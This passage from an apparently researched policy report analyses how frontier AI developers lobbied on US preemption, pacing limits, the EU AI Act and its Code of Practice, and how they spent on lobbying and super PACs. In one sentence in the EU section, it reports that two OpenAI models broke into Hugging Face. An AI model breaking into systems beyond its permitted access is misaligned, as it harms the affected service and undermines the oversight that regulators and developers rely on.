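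On this reading, the draft would have displaced much more than the three frontier safety laws. Bullock's list includes Texas's ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly some state laws on chatbots and children. In *US Federal*, the law firm DLA Piper thought that laws on companion chatbots would survive, since the clause did not apply after deployment. Nobody can be sure, because no earlier federal law uses the phrase "specifically regulating."

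Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that it would do more harm than good as written. He worried less about losing the state laws it would have displaced in 2026 than about losing those that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as AI became more dangerous and voters more concerned. A developer that supported the draft would have accepted a serious audit in return for three years without new state rules on how it builds its models. How good a trade this was depends on what states would have done, which neither the developer nor its critics could know.

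He also wrote that it would be a reasonable compromise for federal rules on transparency, reporting and audits to replace only state rules on the same subjects. The FRONTIER Act moved toward this by limiting its preemption to those three subjects. According to BillTrack50's summary, states keep their authority over consumer protection and minors.

### Calls to limit the pace of development

Neither June plan would have limited how fast a company develops AI, though both treat speed as a danger. Anthropic listed automated AI research among its four covered risks, so developers would have to test for it and report on it. OpenAI wanted developers to share with CAISI their measurements of how much AI contributes to AI research, and wrote that decisions about the pace of innovation should not belong to "any one lab, company, or special interest group."

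In the fall, leaders of both companies called for shared limits. Lehane wanted governments to set common criteria for slowing or stopping, and Amodei wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors.

None of these calls would bind anyone yet. Lehane's request would not constrain anyone as worded. Amodei's second essay on pacing includes ideas for legislation, but they can become enforceable only when someone writes them into a bill. Cimino said in October that the pacing ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out "if or how" to turn them into policy language. Anthropic's own 14-day wait and the pact that state legislators proposed in September are both voluntary.

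The existing bills are only a partial substitute. A suspension order under the FRONTIER Act could halt a training run, but only at one developer and only for an imminent catastrophic risk. It could not slow several companies at once if each company's models looked acceptable but the field as a whole was moving too fast for safety research to keep up.

In its blueprint, OpenAI also asks for legal certainty so that developers can work together on safety, for example by sharing threat intelligence, test methods and lessons from incidents. It does not ask Congress to settle the harder antitrust question of whether competitors could agree to delay their products.

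A binding version of Amodei's waiting period would need fairly little text. Congress would have to define which models trigger the wait, list the research uses that must be delayed, set the number of days, give an inspector access to the developer's internal records and attach a penalty. Inspection would be the hardest part, because the forbidden use would take place on the company's own computers. A developer that wanted the rule could make its request self-binding by publishing those five provisions. As of early December, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have done so.

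## What developers accepted and resisted in Europe

In the European Union, developers have had to respond to a binding law, while in the United States they have mostly argued about rules that might never pass. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and companies offering models in Europe had to decide how to comply with duties they had not chosen. They also tried to change those duties, both while legislators were writing the Act and while experts were working out the details.

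### How the Act and the Code of Practice fit together

The Act puts duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, one that can perform many tasks. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), providers must document their models, adopt copyright policies and publish summaries of their training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must also address dangers such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

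The Code of Practice describes in more detail how to meet these duties. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with systemic-risk models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, which should reduce paperwork and increase legal certainty.

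A company that refuses to sign still has every duty in the Act. It must "demonstrate compliance through other means," according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Suppose the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, asks a developer how it assesses the risk of losing control of a model. A signatory can show that it followed the safety chapter, while a non-signatory has to describe its own method and persuade the office that the method satisfies the law.

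The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. But signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

The duties applied for a year before anyone could enforce them:

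| Date | What happened or will happen |
|---|---|
| July 10, 2025 | The Commission published the final Code |
| August 2, 2025 | The duties for general-purpose models began to apply |
| August 2, 2026 | The AI Office gained the power to enforce them for new models |
| August 24, 2026 | The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information |
| August 2, 2027 | Enforcement extends to models that were already on the market when the duties began |

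The schedule comes from *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice by Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC. The date of the first requests comes from Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions.

The AI Office can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information can itself bring a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion, compared with the $1 million per violation that California can seek under SB 53.

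These powers took effect shortly after two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### Who signed, and the reasons they gave

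As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The list did not include the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai.

| Company | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed the whole Code | The Code reinforces safety and transparency measures that OpenAI already had |
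| Anthropic | Signed the whole Code | The Code advances transparency, safety and accountability, and builds on Anthropic's own policy |
| Google | Signed the whole Code | Google hoped the Code would help Europeans get good AI tools, but worried about copyright, slow approvals and trade secrets |
| Microsoft | Signed the whole Code | Before signing, its president said he wanted "to find a way to be supportive" and welcomed direct contact with the AI Office |
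| xAI | Signed the safety and security chapter | One part of the Act and the Code promotes safety, but other parts harm innovation |
| Meta | Refused | The Code creates legal uncertainty and goes "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" |

The statements by Microsoft and Meta appear in a Reuters report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reposted.

OpenAI and Anthropic both presented the Code as an extension of what they already did. *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its published test results. Anthropic wrote that the safety frameworks the Code requires "build upon" its Responsible Scaling Policy. If they were right, signing added little to their work and mainly meant that dropping those practices could now break the law.

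Google's signature is somewhat better evidence of willingness to accept limits, because the company signed despite warning in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. It did not opt out of any measure, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). But Google had to comply with the Act whether it signed or not, and the Code may simply have been the easier way to comply.

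A signature is a voluntary commitment, so this report does not count it as a proposal for binding rules. It has more force than most voluntary commitments because an enforceable law backs it. OpenAI soon asked California to accept a signature as compliance with state rules.

xAI accepted the chapter on severe risks and resisted the rest. The company called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach," according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It must still meet the Act's copyright and transparency duties in some other way.

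Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). His complaint about the Code's scope matters because the Code is meant to help providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones," according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Any measure with no basis in the Act would therefore be a defect by the Code's own standard. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the Code adequate for showing compliance. This means that following the Code is enough, but the Code could still go further than the Act.

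### OpenAI's 2022 paper on the AI Act

Developers had been trying to shape the Act for years before they had to decide about the Code. In September 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper on the draft law. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes the contents of the paper, which *Time* obtained through freedom of information requests.

The dispute was mainly about the label "high-risk," which brought strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk by itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. The paper contains four requests that can be coded:

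| OpenAI's request | Code | The text that Parliament approved in June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Do not class general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Constraint-removing | Left out the earlier wording that suggested they were |
| Drop an amendment that would class a system as high-risk if its output could pass for a person's | Constraint-removing | Left out the amendment |
| Exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions | Constraint-removing | Contained an exemption close to what OpenAI wanted |
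| Let providers update a system quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment | Constraint-removing | Outcome not reported |

A generous coder might add one self-binding request to the count, because OpenAI said the Act's duty to label AI-generated content was enough to deal with the problem the amendment addressed. This would raise the self-binding share from zero to one in five. There is also a good safety argument for the request about updates, since slow approval could leave a known flaw in place for months.

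Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, said of the amendment, "They got what they asked for." She is right about the text, but that doesn't prove the paper caused the changes. Microsoft and Google had also been lobbying for lighter duties on large AI providers, and legislators may have found the argument convincing on its merits.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group, reported in *Byte by byte* (2023) that large technology companies pressed to limit the rules for foundation models during the final negotiations, which followed Parliament's text. Foundation models are the powerful general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Several major member states supported the companies. The companies did not get everything they wanted, since the final Act still has binding duties for these models.

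### Comments on the drafts of the Code

Thirteen experts began drafting the Code in September 2024, and about 1,000 participants commented. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the process (Euronews, 2025). In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) also accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end.

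Companies had leverage because the Code was voluntary and would have been of little practical use if most large developers had stayed out. In February 2025 Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, called the draft a "step in the wrong direction" and hinted that Google's signature could depend on talks at a summit in Paris, according to the news site DIGIT. He objected in particular to the draft's provisions on copyright and outside testing.

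Meta was harsher. At an event in Brussels that month, Kaplan called the Code "unworkable and infeasible," as Agence Europe reported in *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”* (2025). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that a confidential Meta paper called the second draft "regulatory overreach."

Germany's lobby register contains a more detailed paper on the second draft, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*. It is unsigned but probably came from Google. Its file number includes the date March 31, 2025, which is also the date of Google Germany's register entry about lobbying on the Code, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025). The paper's objections also resemble Walker's.

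The paper makes eight requests:

- require only "reasonable efforts" on copyright opt-outs and checks of acquired data
- keep the copyright provisions from applying outside the EU
- drop mandatory risk assessments by third parties
- limit the list of risks to those a developer can reduce in the model itself
- accept ranges instead of exact figures for matters such as a model's size
- reduce public reporting, including reports every six months
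- narrow the disclosures about training data
- set performance goals without prescribing how to reach them

All eight are constraint-removing, because the Code defines one accepted way to obey a binding law, and weakening it reduces what a signatory must do. A strict coder could still call them non-constraining, since nobody has to sign the Code.

Google later commented under its own name on a separate code about labeling AI-generated content, which helps companies comply with other parts of the Act. Of its 15 recommendations on the second draft, 11 would loosen or remove measures that signatories would have to follow. The other four concern measures that were already optional, so they are non-constraining.

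| Paper | Self-binding | Other-binding | Constraint-removing | Non-constraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on the AI Act, 2022 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Unsigned paper on the Code, 2025 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Google on the labeling code | 0 | 0 | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 23 | 4 | 27 |

The self-binding share in these papers is zero, compared with 7% in the three letters to the White House in March 2025. Some of the difference arises because a company commenting on a draft has little reason to list the clauses it can accept, and these papers cover only what the companies disliked. Still, commenters can ask for stricter terms, as Anthropic did when it sought more detail about tests and safeguards in SB 53's requirements. Neither OpenAI nor Google did so here.

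### Whether the clauses were unworkable or just unwelcome

Developers often said that they supported a rule's aim but that a particular clause was impossible to follow. Some of these objections were valid. The draft labeling code required at least two layers of machine-readable marking, but would accept a single layer if a company proved that the layer performed "at least the same." Google asked, "At least the same as what?" The draft didn't specify a baseline, so a company couldn't prove it had met the standard. Google also argued that requiring companies to offer free detection tools could help attackers learn how to defeat the marks.

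Other objections were about the burden of compliance. The unsigned paper complained that reports every six months would keep "essential personnel away from core business." That may be true, but Anthropic has since promised risk reports at least that often, so the schedule is feasible for a large developer. The request for ranges instead of exact figures is reasonable in some cases. A regulator needs a fairly precise compute figure for a model near the Act's threshold, but a range would do for one far above it.

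The company's proposed alternatives can help distinguish the two kinds of objection. In five of its 11 constraint-removing recommendations, Google's first choice was a looser requirement with the same aim, such as one layer of marking instead of two. In the other six, it was to delete a measure or make it optional. These measures included staff training, internal compliance procedures and cooperation with authorities, which are familiar obligations in other regulated industries. Google argued that many of them had no basis in the Act, and if so, deletion would be the right remedy even if they were workable.

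Meta's claim that the Code was infeasible is harder to accept for the final version. Meta had complained that the draft put unnecessary hurdles in front of Western open-source models, but OpenAI and Mistral, which also release open-weight models, signed the final version. However, Kaplan made the infeasibility claim about a draft, and even Google thought the final text had improved. By July, Kaplan was stressing legal uncertainty and scope instead.

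### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus began as a Commission plan to revise several digital laws, including the AI Act. The resulting amendment postponed the rules for some high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua. Enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models still began in August 2026.

The delay therefore mainly helps companies that supply or use AI in sensitive areas such as hiring, and it helps frontier developers directly only where they offer such systems themselves. 高 reported that the amendment also bans, from December 2, 2026, AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual content without the subject's consent. A developer that endorsed the whole amendment could be coded as constraint-removing for the delay and self-binding for the ban, if both applied to its products.

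Most of what is publicly known about the developers' role comes from their critics. In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl claimed that the Omnibus resulted largely from lobbying by big technology companies, and that the Commission had adopted the companies' main messages. The two groups also made specific allegations about Meta and Google, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Similar wording may indicate influence, but officials already worried about European competitiveness could have reached the same conclusions.

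OpenAI had called for simpler rules before this. When it announced that it would sign the Code, it said it had "advocated for greater simplification and harmonization" for European startups and smaller businesses. OpenAI Ireland's *Wettbewerbsfähige Umsetzung des EU AI Acts in Deutschland* (2026), in Germany's lobby register, states its aim as innovative and competitive AI regulation. Neither statement names a duty to postpone or remove, so both are non-constraining, and neither is a position on the Omnibus.

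### Whether supporters of regulation asked for lighter duties

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems. The same month he told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the AI Act and that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply, a warning he soon withdrew. OpenAI had already asked EU officials for the four changes in its 2022 paper.

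Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Perrigo that OpenAI boasted to politicians about its safety measures but refused when the politicians offered to make those measures "a regulatory floor." An official who knew about OpenAI's first meeting with the Commission, in June 2022, complained that the company's staff had not said what good regulation would look like.

OpenAI's two positions are easier to reconcile than Leufer suggested. A company can want licenses for the most powerful future systems and still think GPT-3 should not face the same rules as software that screens job applicants. OpenAI also told Time it supported the separate category for foundation models in Parliament's text, which required risk assessments and disclosures about copyrighted training data. Under the coding rules, that support counts as self-binding, although the duties were lighter than those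 OpenAI had opposed.

Microsoft and Google argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply a model to a high-risk use, not those that build it. This would have bound many of their customers more than themselves. Google also wrote that it supported the labeling code's "core objective", but in the same paper it asked for 11 measures to be loosened or removed.

Anthropic is the best counterexample to the pattern of supporting the Code in general and then resisting its details. It wrote in its announcement that the industry needed "robust transparency frameworks that hold companies accountable," and it signed the Code, which provides for them. It asked for flexibility but did not name a clause it wanted weakened. xAI is a partial counterexample because it backed the safety chapter but attacked the copyright provisions. Meta openly opposed the Code from the draft stage onward,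 so it does not fit the pattern either.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI and Google because it sets their lobbying papers, written for officials, against an Anthropic announcement written for the public. OpenAI's public announcement about the Code, like Anthropic's, did not ask for any clause to be weakened. A fair test of Anthropic would need its comments on the drafts.

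## What lobbying filings and campaign money reveal

Germany's lobby register contains some of the papers that companies send to officials, including their objections to particular clauses, while federal lobbying reports in the United States include no such material. Much campaign spending is public too, but it is even harder to connect to a particular rule.

### What a federal lobbying report contains

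A company that employs its own federal lobbyists must file a report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. The report contains:

- the names of the client and its lobbyists
- an estimate of total spending, to the nearest $10,000
- the general subjects, such as trade or defense, and the specific issues and bills
- the chambers of Congress and the federal agencies that the lobbyists contacted

The lobbying disclosure form has no field for the client's position. A company trying to strengthen the FRONTIER Act and one trying to defeat it could therefore file identical reports. The spending estimate also covers all of the quarter's lobbying, so an outsider can't tell how much went to any one bill.

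Outside lobbying firms file their own reports for each client. A company's total should already include what it paid those firms, so a reader who adds up all the reports may count the same money twice.

### One Anthropic filing, entry by entry

Anthropic's lobbying report for the third quarter of 2025 listed four in-house lobbyists and $1,010,000 in spending, according to the legislative data service Legis1. Its subjects included funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and faster permits for data centers. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported that Anthropic also listed export controls and the GAIN AI Act, a bill requiring chipmakers to serve American buyers before exporting advanced chips to countries such as China.

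The right code for an entry can depend on which side Anthropic took:

| Entry | Code if Anthropic was in favor | Code if Anthropic was against |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Other-binding | Non-constraining |
| Export controls | Other-binding for chips; self-binding for its own model weights | Non-constraining for chips; constraint-removing for its own model weights |
| NIST funding | Non-constraining | Non-constraining |
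| Faster data center permits | Non-constraining | Non-constraining |

A coder can classify the last two entries from the filing alone, because neither would put a duty on a company. The other two could bind chipmakers or Anthropic itself, and a coder needs other documents to determine Anthropic's position on them. In its March 2025 letter to the White House, Anthropic asked for stricter chip controls and for export limits on certain model weights, so it was probably lobbying for much the same a few months later. The filing itself shows only that Anthropic was still paying people to work on the subject.

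More recent filings have the same gap. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists focused on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues, and met with members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. "AI safety standards" is the most relevant of these subjects and the vaguest. Anthropic published its framework for a federal law that June, so it was presumably asking for binding standards. By October it was circulating a confidential draft bill with weaker terms, and a lobbying report could look the same for either proposal.

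### How much the developers spend

Large technology companies still spend far more on federal lobbying than the companies that make only AI.

| Company | Total for 2025 | A recent quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | $5.99 million (April–June 2026) |
| Google (Alphabet) | $13.10 million | $3.6 million (July–September 2025) |
| Microsoft | $9.36 million | $2.0 million (July–September 2025) |
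| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $1.25 million (April–June 2026) |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.97 million (April–June 2026) |
| OpenAI | – | $1.2 million (April–June 2026) |

*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives the annual totals for the first four companies and reports that Meta spent more on lobbying than any other company in any industry. Google's and Microsoft's quarterly figures come from Axios, Nvidia's come from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, and the rest come from Quartz (2026). The dash means only that no comparable annual figure was available for OpenAI.

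OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying spending is growing quickly from a low base. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, both company records. Both companies set new records in the second quarter. The companies in the table differ more in staff than in spending. All six together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, and 174 of them worked for Alphabet and Meta, according to Fortune (2026).

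The newest figures, for July through September 2026, come from Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying that quarter, 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. Since the start of 2024 they have spent about $37 million, roughly half of it in 2026.

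These totals do not match the table. A 23% increase to $7.5 million implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but their figures in the table add up to only $4.4 million, possibly because the watchdog group also counted reports from outside lobbying firms. Figures for a single company also vary. Legis1's figure for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.01 million, while Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gave $1.18 million. Comparisons between series could therefore be far off, though a trend within one series is probably sound.

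#### The share that concerns AI

No one can calculate what share of Meta's $26.29 million went to AI. Meta, Google and Microsoft also lobby on content moderation, digital taxes, trade, privacy and online safety, and their reports do not break down spending by subject.

The nearest estimate covers AI lobbying as a whole. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. Microsoft, Meta and Google led the spending, which also includes money from organizations that want stricter limits on AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to protect its members' copyrights, paid lobbyists more than $1 million that year, Bloomberg Government reported.

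Some of the growth in AI lobbying may be existing technology lobbying under a new name. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Bloomberg Government that anyone who had done technology lobbying had probably "rebranded" themselves as an AI lobbyist.

Nearly all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's lobbying concerns AI in some sense, because AI is their business. But that includes lobbying for measures on subjects such as power supply and government purchasing, which would bind nobody.

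### States that require lobbyists to take a side

Some states close the gap in the federal form. Reinvent Albany's *Other States Show Whether Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026) gives four clear examples:

- Montana's reports show whether a lobbyist supported an official action, opposed it or wanted to modify it.
- Colorado's clients must report whether they are supporting, opposing, amending or monitoring a bill.
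- Nebraska's lobbyists must show support or opposition.
- Wisconsin's lobbyists must list their position and also upload supporting documents, such as memos.

A New York bill, S9557/A9559, would add a similar requirement. It would have been useful in 2025, during the fight over the RAISE Act.

*CHORUS* (Hall, Basseches and colleagues, 2023) introduces a dataset of interest groups' positions on state bills. The dataset draws on lobbying records and testimony and covers about 13 million positions across 17 states, according to the Institute at Brown for Environment and Society (2024). But it ends in 2022, before legislators wrote any of the frontier safety bills.

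#### What developers declared in Colorado

Colorado's lobbying register records positions on two important AI bills. SB 24-205, which became law in May 2024, mainly concerns discrimination by AI systems. HB25-1212, on AI and public safety, stalled in the state House in May 2025. The positions come from FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* and Colorado Capitol Watch's *Lobbyist Filings for Bill*.

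| Client | SB 24-205 (2024) | HB25-1212 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Amending | Monitoring |
| Microsoft | Amending | No entry |
| Meta | Amending, according to one lobbyist; monitoring, according to others | No entry |
| OpenAI | No entry | No entry |
| Anthropic | No entry | No entry |
| TechNet, a trade association | Amending | Opposing |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association | Opposing | No entry |

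None of the five developers declared support for or opposition to either bill. Google's neutral entry on the public safety bill fits its silence on SB 53 and SB 315, so the register gives no evidence that the company told legislators something different from what it said in public. OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing in the register to compare with their public positions. They may have had no lobbyist working on these bills or left the work to others.

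"Amending" is the least helpful of Colorado's four labels. Google and Microsoft used it for SB 24-205, but so did the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado, which probably wanted different changes. A coder would have to find the amendments before deciding whether a company was asking to bind itself or to remove constraints.

The dates in the register are more useful, because they make it much harder for a company to claim later that it had supported a bill all along. Comcast, for example, moved from monitoring HB25-1212 to opposing it on February 27, 2025, while the bill was still pending. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's recorded opposition to SB 24-205 starts on May 24, 2024, a week after the governor signed it.

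#### The test that Massachusetts could provide

Massachusetts offers a better test because developers have publicly taken opposite sides on the state Senate's plan for outside evaluations (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*). State law requires lobbyists to report each client's position, if any, on the bills they work on.

But lobbyists there report twice a year, and reports for the second half of 2026 are due in mid-January, after the January 5 deadline for a final vote. Even then, an entry might show only a position on the whole economic development bill. A company could support the bill for its business incentives while working to remove the AI section.

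### Trade associations

A trade association files lobbying reports under its own name and does not break down its spending by member. It can therefore fight a bill without leaving a record tied to any individual company.

In Colorado, TechNet opposed the public safety bill that Google was only monitoring. In Illinois, Google and Meta stayed silent on SB 315 while an association they belong to opposed it. Neither case proves that the members directed the opposition, because a large association speaks for many firms and some may disagree. But staying silent was still a choice, since OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to break with the wider industry over the Illinois bill.

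A company can also belong to an association whose positions conflict with its own stated views. OpenAI is a partner company of Chamber of Progress, according to Bloomberg Government, and both OpenAI and Anthropic belonged to the AI Progress coalition with Google and Meta. A coder who attributed every association's position to every member would record the same company as both for and against some bills. It is more accurate to list associations' positions separately and note whether each member publicly agreed, disagreed or said nothing.

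Trade associations sometimes publish details that lobbying registers leave out. In December 2024, seven months after SB 24-205 became law, the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce drafted a joint list of changes, *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024). One proposal would apparently have tied the law's definition of algorithmic discrimination to violations of existing anti-discrimination law. If so, "amending" meant narrowing the law, at least for TechNet, and a member that made the same request would be coded as constraint-removing.

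### Political groups with AI money

Since 2025, people and companies in the AI industry have also put large sums into elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

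| Group | Main donors | Aim | Main spending | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores; about $10 million in the general election | Bores lost; its biggest bet on a competitive general election race also lost |
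| Public First | Donors include Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic funds an associated nonprofit | Stronger safeguards | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost; mixed results in November |
| California Leads | Mostly Meta and Google | Electing moderate Democrats over more progressive ones | $17 million in state legislative races | Almost all of its candidates won |

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, and Public First followed a few months later to oppose it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on the Democratic primary for Congress in New York's 12th District. One of the candidates there was Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, which binds frontier developers. Leading the Future defeated Bores, who finished second, but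 the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

Both networks mostly avoided close races after that. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest exception was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the election.

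Public First had mixed results in November. According to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, it spent $600,000 against a Republican incumbent in Colorado's 8th District, who lost. In Alabama's 2nd, it had spent $960,000 in the primary supporting a Republican who went on to lose the general election.

#### Meta and Google in California

Chenoweth (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that AI super PACs on both sides also entered state elections. Two new groups with technology money, California Leads and Grow California, were active in California's legislative races. Grow California spent $24 million and relied mainly on the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the investor Tim Draper. Together the two groups accounted for 30% of all independent spending on those races, according to Wolffe (2026) in *Voters rebuked Elon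 Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races*.

In one Assembly primary, special interests spent $9.2 million attacking the labor leader Ada Briceño and promoting Mark Pulido, a more moderate Democrat. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Briceño, whose polling had shown her well ahead of Pulido, said he got past the primary only because of the spending. As the losing candidate, she has reason to say that, but $9.2 million is a lot of money for a state legislative seat.

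The contest is weak evidence about AI rules in particular. Airbnb and a cryptocurrency investor do not share Meta's interest in frontier safety law, and a business can prefer a moderate to a union-backed progressive because of taxes, labor law or data centers.

#### Why win rates mislead

A political group can improve its record by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* cited political analysts who said technology groups won in California mostly this way, by supporting Democrats in safe districts. White looked at 12 competitive congressional races that news organizations had called by the morning after the election. The side that AI and cryptocurrency groups supported had lost nine. Most of the money in those races came from cryptocurrency groups, so the count is only a rough guide to the results of AI spending.

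Losses are no easier to interpret, because the elections strongly favored Democrats, and many Republican candidates would have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), from the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports that Tomorrow Together, a committee that supports regulation of AI and data centers, won all six races it entered. But it also says it is unclear how strongly AI affected the results for Congress. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more voters cited other factors, such as the cost of living.

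### Whose position the money represents

Some of the money supports regulation, including Public First's $15 million for Bores. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore overstated the case when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability." Lobbying totals can't support his claim either, because they don't show whether a company lobbied for or against regulation. Anthropic outspent OpenAI on lobbying in the first half of 2026 while asking for more binding rules on developers than most of its rivals did.

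The policy aim of campaign money is usually clearer than that of lobbying money, but the money is harder to attribute to a company. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described super PACs "backed by OpenAI" that aimed to block state AI rules. The known money came from OpenAI's president and his wife, and from investors, not from the company. One super PAC, Leading the Future, called for federal rules that override state laws, which the coding rules would classify as constraint-removing if OpenAI had made the call. OpenAI asked for preemption in its own documents, so a coder should count it from those.

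OpenAI and Leading the Future have also acted differently. OpenAI backed SB 315 before it passed, while Build American AI, the super PAC's nonprofit arm, backed it only afterward. Leading the Future spent millions to defeat Bores in the June 2026 primary, a month before OpenAI praised the RAISE Act. One explanation is that Brockman's politics are separate from OpenAI's. A less flattering one is that OpenAI benefits from a group that punishes legislators who write such laws while the company gets credit for accepting them. The public record is not enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

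The separation is not complete. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told Wired that he had advised Brockman on political spending "in a very general way," according to Transformer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but that leaves open whether he had agreed with its aims.

Anthropic's case is different because the company itself gave money. According to Sledge, it contributed at least $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit associated with the Public First network, on the condition that the group not spend it on elections. The condition keeps Anthropic's name off campaign advertisements. It may matter less in practice, because the group can use Anthropic's money for policy work and spend more of its other donations on candidates. The gift is good evidence that Anthropic wants more AI regulation in general, but it does not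 commit the company to any specific duty. Amodei's $1 million was a personal donation, so a coder should treat it like Brockman's.

Meta and Google gave to California Leads as companies, so the money was clearly theirs. But they gave it to elect candidates, not to pass or defeat a particular bill. A newly elected moderate could vote for an AI safety law next year, as many moderates did for SB 53, and the donors could not prevent that vote.

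## What predicts whether a developer asks to be bound

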